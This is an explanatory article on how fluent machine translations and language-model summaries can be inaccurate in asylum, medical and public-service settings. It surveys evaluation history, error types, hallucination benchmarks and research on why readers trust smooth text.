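# Fluency as a misleading sign of accuracy in high-stakes machine translation and text generation

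## Fluency, accuracy and who is able to check a translation

Machine translation uses software to turn a text in one language (the source language) into a text in another (the target language). The software may be a dedicated program such as Google Translate or a general language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Current systems usually produce text that reads well but is not always accurate, and a reader who does not know the source language has little to judge it by except how it reads. Asylum officials, doctors, police officers and lawyers all work with such translations. Many of them also work with summaries, transcripts and drafts that language models write in the reader's own language, and these can also read smoothly while containing factual errors.

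Specialists distinguish fluency from adequacy. Fluency is how natural and well formed a text is in its own language, regardless of its accuracy. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of its source.

### Where the two measures come from

The terms "adequacy" and "fluency", and the procedure for judging them, date from a US defence research programme of the early 1990s, though the idea is older. In 1992 the programme had panels of three professional translators grade the output of competing systems. Such panels were hard to assemble and slow to agree, so White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave the same output to nine people who knew only one language. These judges rated adequacy by looking for the content of a human translation in the machine's version, and fluency by deciding whether each sentence was well formed. Using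 a five-point scale, they took 11 minutes to judge a passage for adequacy and four for fluency, compared with 26 minutes for the expert panel.

By January 1994 the programme had thirty evaluators reading English machine translations from French, Spanish and Japanese. According to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994), they first took a comprehension test on the passages, then rated the fluency of each sentence. For the fluency rating they saw only the machine translation, so they judged it "without knowing the accuracy of the content". They then received a professional translation, cut into fragments mostly shorter than a sentence, and judged how far the information in each fragment was present in the machine translation. Hutchins (1997) later described the fluency test as judging whether the output reads like good English, "irrespective of accuracy".

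Anyone who knows the output language can judge fluency from the output alone, but judging adequacy also requires some access to the meaning of the original. The evaluators in this procedure could not read the originals and relied on a professional translation placed beside the machine's. An asylum office or hospital ward normally uses machine translation because no such translation exists, which leaves its staff able to judge fluency but not adequacy unless they have some other access to the original's meaning.

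Machine translation has changed a great deal since 1994, when the output was plainly clumsy and a reader could hardly have mistaken it for the work of a careful translator. On a scale from 0 to 1, systems translating French into English that year scored between 0.34 and 0.55 for fluency and between 0.55 and 0.79 for adequacy, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. IBM's CANDIDE, which relied on statistical language modelling, already did relatively better on fluency than on adequacy. It came within 0.03 of the best system on fluency but fell 0.15 short of it on adequacy. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one system and twenty passages.

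### One sentence, four ways

Suppose a Spanish medicine leaflet contains the line "No tome más de dos pastillas al día". An English translation can succeed or fail on fluency and accuracy separately.

| | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | Do not take more than two tablets a day. | Take more than two tablets a day. |
| **Not fluent** | Not to take more of two tablets at day. | To take more of two tablets at day. |

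The inadequate versions have lost a single word, the "no" at the start. In broken English, that loss does limited damage because the reader can see that something is wrong and may ask a pharmacist. A cautious reader may also disregard a correct instruction because it is in broken English. The dangerous version is "Take more than two tablets a day", a misleading translation, meaning one that is fluent but inadequate. Nothing in its grammar or wording distinguishes it from a correct sentence.

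Knowledge of the subject can sometimes reveal errors that knowledge of the language does not. A nurse might find "take more than two" a strange instruction for a leaflet and look again. But if the error had changed two tablets to three, the sentence would have been just as fluent, and plausible too.

### Who can read what

Whether fluency misleads anyone depends on who is reading. For example, an official who reads an asylum applicant's written statement in English translation may not be able to read the original. She can tell whether the English is smooth, but that doesn't show her whether the translation is accurate.

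A patient who goes home with translated discharge instructions is in much the same position. He reads them in his own language and cannot check them against the doctor's English. Remembering some of what the doctor said or did may help a little, but he is also the one taking the medication, so a translation error could harm him.

The doctor who sent those instructions has the opposite problem. She wrote them, so she knows exactly what they mean, but she cannot read Somali and cannot tell a fluent translation from a garbled one. Fluency therefore cannot mislead her, but the output also gives her no evidence of whether it is accurate.

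A doctor who can't check a translation herself might look to the patient for signs of a mistake. In *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022) reviewed work on translation in high-stakes settings and found advice to clinicians to watch patients' faces for confusion. They noted that nobody had evaluated whether this works. There is reason to doubt that it works in the worst case, when a fluent instruction gives the wrong dose. A garbled instruction may well make a patient look confused, but a fluent one gives him no reason to, so the doctor sees no sign of the error.

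Only a bilingual reader can judge adequacy directly by comparing the two texts. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the second language this takes by testing 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The researchers had planted errors in the second and third translations. In one of these messages, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The English translation had "write" in place of "stepped on", which suggested the other picture, a wall of sticky notes.

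Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the disfluent translations but missed the inadequate ones, and when an inadequate translation pointed to the wrong picture, they tended to follow it. Some knowledge of the source language was therefore not enough to catch the errors that mattered. Visitors with no Spanish noticed none of the errors, not even the awkward English that other English speakers had picked out when the researchers tested their materials. This suggests that disfluent text does not always put readers on their guard. However, the highly proficient group had only 36 people and the group without Spanish had 63, and the only thing at stake was a lost item in a story.

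### Text the reader could check

Language models also summarise interviews, turn recordings into transcripts or medical notes, and draft legal documents. The distinction between fluency and adequacy also applies to these tasks. The source is the interview, the recording or the body of case law, and the output is adequate if it reflects that source fully and correctly. Content that has no basis in the source is usually called a hallucination.

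A caseworker with an English summary of an English interview transcript, however, can read both. She could check the summary against the transcript, as a bilingual reader can check a translation against its source, but she often has the summary so that she doesn't need to read the transcript.

Britain's asylum system works this way. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that finds and summarises policy information about applicants' countries. The stated reason for using them is that decision-makers spend substantial time on this reading. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group (2026) reports that the policy tool was in full use from July 2025 and the transcript tool from April 2026. It objects that both tools generate new text rather than retrieving existing text as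 a search engine would, and so can omit facts relevant to a decision.

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. A caseworker who doubts a sentence in a summary can check it against the transcript in a minute, but to be sure that nothing is missing she has to read the whole transcript, and then the tool has saved her no time. A lawyer with a machine-drafted brief has a milder version of this problem. He can look up every case the brief cites, but that will not reveal a relevant case it leaves out.

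In medicine, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reviewed recent studies of translated and generated text and called apparent fluency "an unreliable proxy for safety". Discharge instructions can be highly readable but mishandle the dose. Software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note can produce fluent notes that get medications wrong. The review also points out that a single workflow may transcribe a patient's speech, translate it and then summarise it, and that each step can add an error. A doctor who checks the final note against the translation has checked only the summary, not the transcription or the translation.

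### Reliance and calibration

Researchers use "over-reliance" for accepting machine output that is wrong and "under-reliance" for rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right output and rejecting the wrong.

Suppose a clerk checks 100 machine-translated sentences, of which 90 are right and ten are misleading. She accepts 88 of the right ones and eight of the misleading ones, so she has under-relied on the machine twice and over-relied on it eight times. She made the correct decision on 90 sentences but missed 80% of the errors. A colleague who accepted the entire batch unread would also be correct on 90. The share of wrong outputs a person accepts is therefore a much better guide to whether they are checking anything than their overall accuracy.

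Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. A well-calibrated confidence score helps a reader only if it also separates good output from bad. If the software labels each of those 100 sentences "90% certain", it is perfectly calibrated, whereas "99% certain" would be overconfident. But the clerk still does not know which ten sentences to distrust. Now suppose the software labels 50 sentences "98% certain" and the other 50 "82% certain", with one error in the first group and nine in the second. The calibration is just as good, but a bilingual colleague can now find nine of the ten errors by checking only the less certain half.

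People's confidence can also be well or badly calibrated. In the museum experiment, the type of translation error made no significant difference to how confident visitors were in their choice of picture, even though one type led many of them to choose the wrong one. Xiao and colleagues interpret their results as showing that visitors without good Spanish often went along with a bad translation because they couldn't assess it and didn't know what else to do. People can therefore over-rely on a translation without believing that it is accurate. A warning to be careful is of little use to someone who already doubts a translation but can't check it.

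### How widely public services use these tools

The available figures come from surveys of people who chose to answer, so they are better evidence that the practice is common than of how common it is. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 18% of US doctors said they used AI for translation, up from 14% in 2024. More said they used it to write in English, with 30% using it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% for summaries of patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024.

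Research that CIOL, the professional body for linguists, presented at a parliamentary meeting in June 2025 found that a third of some 2,500 frontline public service workers in Britain had used AI translation at work, including for medical consent forms and information about doses. *Reaching multilingual communities* (Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez, 2026) found that 24 of 41 respondents from charities, councils and community groups in the West Midlands said their organisation used machine translation, and that policies on its use were rare. Where guidance does exist, staff may not know of it. Under national guidance, English primary care services should avoid online tools such as Google Translate because nobody can vouch for the quality of the translations. In *Translation in the NHS*, do Carmo and Herbert (2025) asked health service trusts what policy they followed, and only one mentioned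 this guidance.

*Automatic translation in public services* (İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey, of 449 public employees in Finland in autumn 2025. Police officers were the largest occupation. Of the respondents, 82% had used automatic translation to get past a language barrier at work. Half of these users did so at least weekly, 61.7% used it to communicate with or inform the public, and 52.4% had used a chatbot for it. In a British survey a year earlier, only 10% had used a chatbot, but most of those respondents worked in health and social care, so the year between the surveys does not fully explain the gap.

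Much of the Finnish use was between Finnish, Swedish and English, which the staff could mostly read. They also used machine translation for Russian, Ukrainian and Arabic, which fewer of them could read. About 14% of users listed translation from Finnish into Russian and 7% from Russian into Finnish, while only six respondents reported knowing any Russian. Ukrainian showed a similar imbalance. Some people may have named Finnish first out of habit. If they did mean the direction of translation, these employees were more often in the doctor's position than in the asylum official's, sending out text they could not read.

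## How models produce fluent errors

### One token at a time

A translation model writes a sentence one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the most probable token or samples from the most probable ones. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end.

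If x is the source text and y is the translation, the probability of the whole translation is

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

A model calculates the probability of an output sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the source and the tokens already written. Training adjusts the model to assign high probabilities to the texts it learns from. No term in the formula measures whether the finished sentence means the same as the source.

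Suppose the source is "Tome una pastilla cada seis horas" (take one tablet every six hours) and the model has so far written "Take one tablet every". Bayes' rule splits the probability of the next word into two parts:

P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) = P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × [P(x | y₁, …, yₜ) / P(x | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

The first part is how likely the word is to follow "Take one tablet every", regardless of the source. The part in brackets is how much better the source fits the translation once that word is added. The split shows what happens when the source gives little evidence, although models do not calculate the two parts separately.

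In an invented example, English dosing instructions continue with "eight" 30% of the time and "six" 20% of the time. A clearly printed "seis" in the Spanish source multiplies the probability of "six" by 4.8, raising it to 96%, and divides the probability of every other word by 20. But if the source is a muffled recording in which the number could be anything, it multiplies the probability of every number by about 1, so "eight" remains the most likely at about 30%. "Hours" is almost certain to follow either number. The result is the fluent sentence "Take one tablet every eight hours", in which the number comes from patterns in English rather than from the Spanish source.

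The 30% in that example at least hinted at trouble, but a wrong word can also have a high probability. In Spain, "El niño está constipado" means that the child has a cold, but in much of Latin America it means that he is constipated. A model trained mainly on Latin American text might give "constipated" 90% and mistranslate a mother from Madrid. The 90% reflects how well the word fits the training data, which may be a poor guide to this speaker. Correct words can also have low probabilities. If "tablets" gets 55% and "pills" 40%, either word would do, and neither figure is the chance that the translation is accurate. Confidence scores that rely on token probabilities start with both problems.

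### The main kinds of fluent error

The examples below are invented. Each English sentence is one that a native speaker might have written.

| Error | Spanish original | Fluent but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Tome una con comida, salvo si tiene náuseas. | Take one with food. | Take one with food, unless you feel sick. |
| Lost negation | No deje de tomarlo. | Stop taking it. | Do not stop taking it. |
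| Wrong pronoun | Llegó con su hija. | He arrived with his daughter. | She arrived with her daughter. |
| Wrong number | Tome una cada seis horas. | Take one every eight hours. | Take one every six hours. |
| Wrong word sense | El niño está constipado. | The child is constipated. | The child has a cold. |
| Detached hallucination | Me duele el pecho desde ayer. | The doctor will see you shortly. | My chest has hurt since yesterday. |

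The pronoun error has a separate cause. Spanish can leave out "he" or "she", and "su" can mean his, her, their or your, so the sentence does not show who arrived, but English requires a choice of pronoun. An earlier sentence may give the answer, but software that translates each sentence alone cannot use it and will tend to produce whichever pronoun is more common in such sentences. Even when given whole documents, leading systems had trouble with gender in some language pairs in the 2025 round of WMT, an annual conference at which research groups compare translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) also lists specialist terminology and non-standard input among the remaining weaknesses.

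Hallucinations vary in how far they depart from the source, and researchers classify them in several overlapping ways. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) uses the word only for severe errors, and separates translations with no support in the source from those in which a large part lacks support. Smaller inventions can be harder to notice. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", which a language model translated into Chinese correctly except for adding that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

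Some failures, such as a word repeated dozens of times or text in the wrong language, are obvious to anyone who can read the output, but a doctor who cannot read Somali may miss even these.

### What makes these errors more likely

Neural networks were replacing older statistical translation systems in the mid-2010s, and Koehn and Knowles (2017) described their main drawback early on. Martindale and Carpuat (2018) summarise it in *Fluency Over Adequacy*. Neural translation was consistently more fluent than statistical translation, but it could produce fluent text unrelated to the source when the model had too little training data or the subject was unfamiliar. Translation has improved greatly since then, but both conditions still matter.

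The effect of scarce data is better documented. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) found hallucination rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mainly those involving languages with little training data. Slator's trade-press summary, *Machine Translation Hallucination*, names Pashto, Tamil, Azerbaijani and Welsh among the languages affected. In such languages, repetition was less common and detached hallucination more common, which the researchers took as a sign that models "rely less on the source context". Detached hallucinations are less visible than repetition, so the models' failures tended to be harder to notice in the languages where they were weakest.

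Current language models still do this in the least-resourced languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes a preliminary look at translations into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Hallucinations were widespread, especially in medical conversations, where models often invented the entire set. Some inventions were racist or violent, which would probably have made a reader suspicious. Others were on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and a few were built around a single key word. We would expect this last pattern from the dosing example if the model used only one word of the source and generated the rest from what it had learned about English.

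Models can also write in a better-resourced neighbouring language instead of the one requested. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) had seven models translate the same documents and used automatic scores to choose the best versions. Of the 198 texts chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, systems asked to write Maasai often wrote Swahili.

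Dialect causes a similar problem. In 2025, several systems that were asked for Egyptian Arabic instead wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Bilingual judges scored them below 5 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 scored 77. The low scores reflect the wrong variety more than wrong meaning, since many Egyptians can read the standard language. Dialect in the source text is more dangerous, because a Spanish word like "constipado", whose meaning varies by region, can lead to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

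When translating noisy speech, a model often works from an automatic transcript that already contains errors. Speech received the lowest scores overall in 2025. The best system for English into Estonian averaged 71 on speech, 83 on news and 97 on fiction, although a few language pairs showed no such gap. In the 2026 data, Kanojia and colleagues found that their chosen translations scored 14 points below human translations of the same passages on speech, and fewer than four points below on everything else. Much of the shortfall on speech came from weaker models. The chosen speech translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 80, while those from smaller open models averaged 53.

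### How often current systems get it wrong

The oldest count of misleading translations comes from the 2016 WMT evaluation. Martindale and Carpuat found 434 among 43,911 segments, or 0.99%, where a segment was usually one sentence. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a 100-sentence statement would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The count covers news translation by systems from a decade ago, many of which produced text too clumsy to mislead anyone, so it should not be used as an estimate of the current rate.

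In more recent WMT evaluations, bilingual annotators instead mark each error in a passage as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. In 2025 a passage was usually a paragraph of around 100 words. The error counts below are averages across all the systems that people judged, including weak ones.

| From English into | Minor errors per passage | Major errors per passage | Best system's score | Human translation's score |
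|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | 2.7 | 1.1 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Japanese translations had about one major error in every five paragraphs, and Icelandic translations had nearly two per paragraph. Small differences between languages mean little, because different people annotated them and some marked far more errors than others. The Maasai row is the least reliable. Even the human translation scored under 10, and the four annotators hardly agreed.

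These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday text. The organisers chose difficult news, speech and social media posts, then had people judge the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. They also avoided subjects that need expert annotators, so the results are weak evidence of error rates in discharge letters or witness statements. A major error does not necessarily mislead readers, since annotators mark bad grammar as well as wrong meaning.

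The 2026 evaluation is larger but no easier to convert into a rate of misleading translations. Annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and rated 49.1% of them major, according to Kanojia and colleagues, but they did not record the type of each error. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, assembled from the seven models, averaged 0.55 major errors per segment, compared with 0.30 for human translations and 0.36 for machine translations corrected by a human (post-editing). The comparison is rough, because human versions existed for only six of the entry's 16 language pairs. The entry also came thirteenth out of 44, so the best systems were probably closer to human translation. The 2026 figures can't be compared with those for 2025 to measure progress, because WMT (2026) added instructions on matters such as tone and terminology and counted any failure to follow them as a translation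 error.

### What language models changed

Most of the 2025 entrants built their systems on general language models. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the human translations were checked less thoroughly than a sworn translation would be, so the result does not show that the model equals the best human practice. But for widely used languages and general subjects, readers are much less likely to meet a serious error in 2026 than they were in 2016.

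The old tests for hallucination have become too easy. Wu and colleagues report that leading language models had a hallucination rate of 0% on them, because the tests consist of sentences that caused earlier kinds of system to hallucinate. Language models fail in different ways. A dedicated translation model learns only to translate, whereas a language model treats "translate this" as an instruction and continues the text from there. According to Wu and colleagues, the model's tendency to produce a likely continuation can override the instruction. The model may then paraphrase the source without translating it, switch to another language, or elaborate on what the writer said.

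Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, still describe fluent but unfaithful output as a critical obstacle to using machine translation. They had professional translators annotate 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs so that developers could train and test ways of detecting such output.

### The benchmark behind "33 to 60%"

A much higher figure has circulated since late 2025. In *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, Voss (2026) reported that language models "hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%". Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reported the results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board", but noted that the benchmark was a stress test.

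The figure comes from Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University, and it applies only to sentences on which a model had already hallucinated. They had four language models translate about four million English sentences into 11 widely used languages, which produced some 16 million translations. Three models screened the output for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the flagged translations. They confirmed 5,435 cases, or about one in 3,000 of all the translations. The researchers then tested 17 models on the source sentences from those cases. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33%. The paper gives the highest rate as nearly 58%, but also lists one small model at 84%.

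The 33% figure means that a third of the sentences that had made one model hallucinate also made the best of the 17 hallucinate. On the unselected text, the rate peaked at about 0.24%, for passages of under 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again in longer passages. Many of the hallucinations would not have misled a reader, because about two-thirds of those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language.

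The low figures need as much care as the high ones. The rate of one in 3,000 covers only hallucinations, which would not normally include a lost "not" or a wrong dose. The languages were all well resourced, and the linguists checked only what the screening models had flagged, so they could not find what those models had missed. The ranking of the 17 models is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the judges and also finished in the top three.

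### How much fluency tells a reader

Fluency is evidence of accuracy only if accurate sentences are fluent more often than inaccurate ones. For example, two systems might each be accurate on 90% of sentences. In the clumsy system, 80% of accurate sentences and 20% of inaccurate ones are fluent. In the polished system, those figures rise to 99% of accurate sentences and 95% of inaccurate ones. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

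| Out of 1,000 sentences | Clumsy system | Polished system |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fluent | 720 | 891 |
| Accurate but not fluent | 180 | 9 |
| Inaccurate but fluent | 20 | 95 |
| Inaccurate and not fluent | 80 | 5 |
| Chance that a fluent sentence is accurate | 97.3% | 90.4% |

With the clumsy system, 720 of the 740 fluent sentences are accurate, so a reader who sees a fluent sentence can raise her confidence that it is accurate from 90% to 97.3%. With the polished system, 891 of the 986 fluent sentences are accurate, so her confidence should rise only from 90% to 90.4%. Fluency multiplies the odds of accuracy by 80/20 = 4 in the first case and by 99/95 ≈ 1.04 in the second.

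The difference matters most to someone who uses bad English as a signal to get help. If she sends every disfluent sentence to a human translator, she catches 80 of the clumsy system's 100 errors, but the translator also checks 180 sentences unnecessarily. If she does the same with the polished system, she catches five errors and misses 95.

A polished system may also be more accurate. If it were right 98% of the time, with the other figures unchanged, a fluent sentence would be 98.1% likely to be accurate. Fluency would add only 0.1 percentage points to the confidence justified by the system's record. That record depends on the language, the subject and the quality of the source. If the same system were right only half the time in a language with little training data, its sentences would read just as well, but a fluent one would be only 51% likely to be accurate.

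## How readers turn fluency into trust

Fluency is now such weak evidence of accuracy that readers ought to give it little weight. They may give it more partly because, as psychologists have found, people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to take in. This ease is called processing fluency. It describes the reader's experience, whereas the fluency of a translation describes the text. The two usually go together, since well-formed sentences are easier to read than broken ones, but a well-formed sentence is still hard to read when it is printed in pale yellow.

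### Easy to read, easy to believe

The best-known demonstration that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read is Reber and Schwarz's (1999) *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Statements in blue or red were easy to read, while those in green, yellow or light blue were harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true more often than that.

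The effect Reber and Schwarz found was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, report it as a difference between averages of 0.13 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, an easy statement would seem truer than a hard one in about 54% of random pairings, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Later experiments that made statements easier or harder to see produced effects from 0.12 to 1.65 standard deviations, too wide a range to give a single dependable estimate.

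Text that is easier to read may not reliably seem truer. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. They also tested whether an unexpected switch from hard to easy text makes a statement seem true, and found no effect. After combining their results with published ones, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

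There is better evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer, perhaps because they are easier to read the second time. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated an effect size of 0.37, which means that a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one in about 60% of random pairings. Repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory, so easier reading may not explain the whole effect.

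The effect of repetition nearly disappears when people have to judge whether a statement is true the first time they read it, which matters for anyone designing a checking procedure. Ye and colleagues found that the later effect was then only 0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. Some experiments suggest that this protection fades after about two days. Specific signs that a statement was false, such as an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference.

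These findings apply only loosely to translation, because the experiments varied colour or repetition but not grammar. Different kinds of ease can also have different effects. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Whittlesea (1993) in which people read words such as "boat" after phrases that made them predictable, such as "The stormy seas tossed the". Predictable words seemed closer in meaning to words on an earlier list, but more clearly printed words did not. Language models tend to produce predictable continuations, so their text may affect judgements of meaning more than coloured print does, though Whittlesea did not ask about truth. Schwarz et al. (2021) point out that a reader's knowledge and native language also affect how easy the same words are to process, so a translation that reads smoothly to one official may not to another.

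### A habit that people can unlearn

It may be reasonable for readers to trust text that is easy to process. Silva and colleagues note that people mostly tell each other things they believe, and that a fact has one true version but many false ones. A familiar statement is therefore more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. Readers may have learned to trust fluent translations in a similar way, because for decades the clumsiest machine output was often the least accurate.

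If people learn from experience to trust fluent statements, different experience should change how they judge them. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, had people judge easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each one whether they were right. The true statements all appeared in colours that made them hard to read, and the false ones in colours that made them easy to read. When these people then judged statements whose truth they did not know, they rated the hard-to-read ones as more likely to be true. They also came to judge new statements truer than repeated ones, although their training had varied only the colour.

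Silva and colleagues found the habit of trusting fluent statements harder to change when they trained people on repetition. In a second experiment, people who had learned to distrust high-contrast print did not extend that distrust to repeated statements. Training may therefore work only for the cue it uses. Unkelbach's participants also got feedback after every judgement, whereas an asylum official who accepts a misleading translation may never find out, and so has little chance to unlearn the habit.

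### The first direct test with translations

In a 2018 paper, Martindale and Carpuat reported an experiment on how translation errors affect users' trust, the first they knew of. American adults read five machine translations of news passages, presented as the output of a single system. After each one, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and gave both ratings again.

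The first three translations and the last were good. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one and 28 saw a misleading one, all of the same passage. The researchers expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most. In earlier work on software that helps people recognise faces, users had lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

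The disfluent translation reduced trust in the system more than the misleading one did. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the control group's change. Seeing the correct human translation did not lower people's trust in the misleading one, which they rated at 3.00 beforehand and 3.11 afterwards.

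The misleading translation may still have affected trust, even though the result from 28 people was not significant. The reported standard deviation of 1.50 gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in trust of about −0.8 to +0.4. A moderate loss is therefore still possible, but a loss as large as the 1.19 points that followed the disfluent translation is unlikely.

It is less certain that fluency caused the difference. Each kind of error had only one example, so something peculiar to either text could have produced the result. The disfluent translation was also fairly inadequate, and so hard to follow that half of the people who answered every other comprehension question correctly got its meaning wrong. They may have lost trust because they could not understand it, rather than because of its grammar. The groups also began with different attitudes. Of those who later saw the misleading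 translation, 57% had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the disfluent one.

The most serious gap in Martindale and Carpuat's experiment is that they checked whether people had understood the machine translation, but not whether they had understood the correct human translation. Some people may not have noticed that the two disagreed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people forgave the error or missed it even with the correct translation in front of them.

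*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) studies believability, which is how likely a translation seems to have the right meaning to a reader who does not know the source language. Annotators' ratings showed that believability was closely related to fluency but distinct from it, and a first look at the examples suggested that features of the meaning might explain the difference. The leaflet's "Take more than two tablets a day", for example, is fluent but not very believable.

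Trust ratings also don't show what people do with a translation. In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) argue that a system succeeds only if it helps its users do their job. They tested people on scanning translated text the way intelligence analysts do.

### What museum visitors noticed and what they did

In the Washington museum experiment, Xiao and colleagues also measured the decisions of 452 visitors. Before visitors chose each picture, the researchers asked them whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. After each choice, they told visitors whether it was correct. The researchers planted three kinds of error and randomly assigned each visitor to one kind.

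Some visitors saw disfluent translations, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree". A second group saw inadequate translations that matched the wrong picture, and a third saw inadequate translations that did not. The second and third groups sometimes read identical English. For both, a message about several small screens ("pantallas chicas") became "There were several girls in glasses". The second group's right picture showed a set of framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses. The third group's right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so the mistranslation still matched it.

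| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed disfluent translations | Noticed inadequate translations | Did worse when the translation matched the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Noticed" means that the group rated those translations significantly lower than accurate ones. By the statistical model's main estimate, a translation matching the wrong picture cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth. For example, visitors who would have been right 90% of the time with an accurate translation would be right about half the time with one that matched the wrong picture. Visitors' confidence did not fall with their accuracy, though it was higher among those with better Spanish.

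At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 among those whose inadequate translations had not matched the wrong picture, 2.90 among those whose inadequate translations had matched it, and 2.81 among those who had seen disfluent translations. Both lower scores differed significantly from 3.00, but not from each other. The small gap between 3.00 and 2.90 is between two groups that had both read inadequate translations, some of them word for word the same. The groups differed in whether the error had led them to the wrong picture. Visitors seem to have responded more to being told that they had chosen wrongly, which they could observe, than to the inadequacy itself.

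These results complicate the idea that readers simply take smooth text to be accurate. If they did, visitors who could not read Spanish should have objected to a translation that had speakers hanging from an "aol". But they may have taken the odd word for a name or a foreign term. The errors were also milder than the barely comprehensible passage in the 2018 experiment. With 63 people spread over three conditions, only about 20 visitors without Spanish would have seen the disfluent translations, too few to rule out a modest reaction.

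Some of the disfluent translations also changed the meaning. One turned a stringed instrument into a "bristle instrument", and another turned a note about a book into "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book". So neither the museum experiment nor the 2018 one fully separates bad English from wrong meaning.

Xiao and colleagues attribute visitors' over-reliance to a lack of ways to check the translations. Visitors who had followed an inadequate translation to the wrong picture were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those without good Spanish. Visitors with less Spanish were less likely overall to call a translation correct, which fits the idea that they followed translations they did not fully believe.

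However, the museum visitors in the experiment had to pick one of two pictures, and for those without Spanish the translation was the only useful evidence. Following it was sensible even for a visitor who seriously doubted it. A doctor or caseworker can sometimes call an interpreter or postpone a decision, and the experiment did not measure how often people would do so. The visitors had also volunteered for a language study, so they may have read more carefully than most users.

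### Confidence in generated answers

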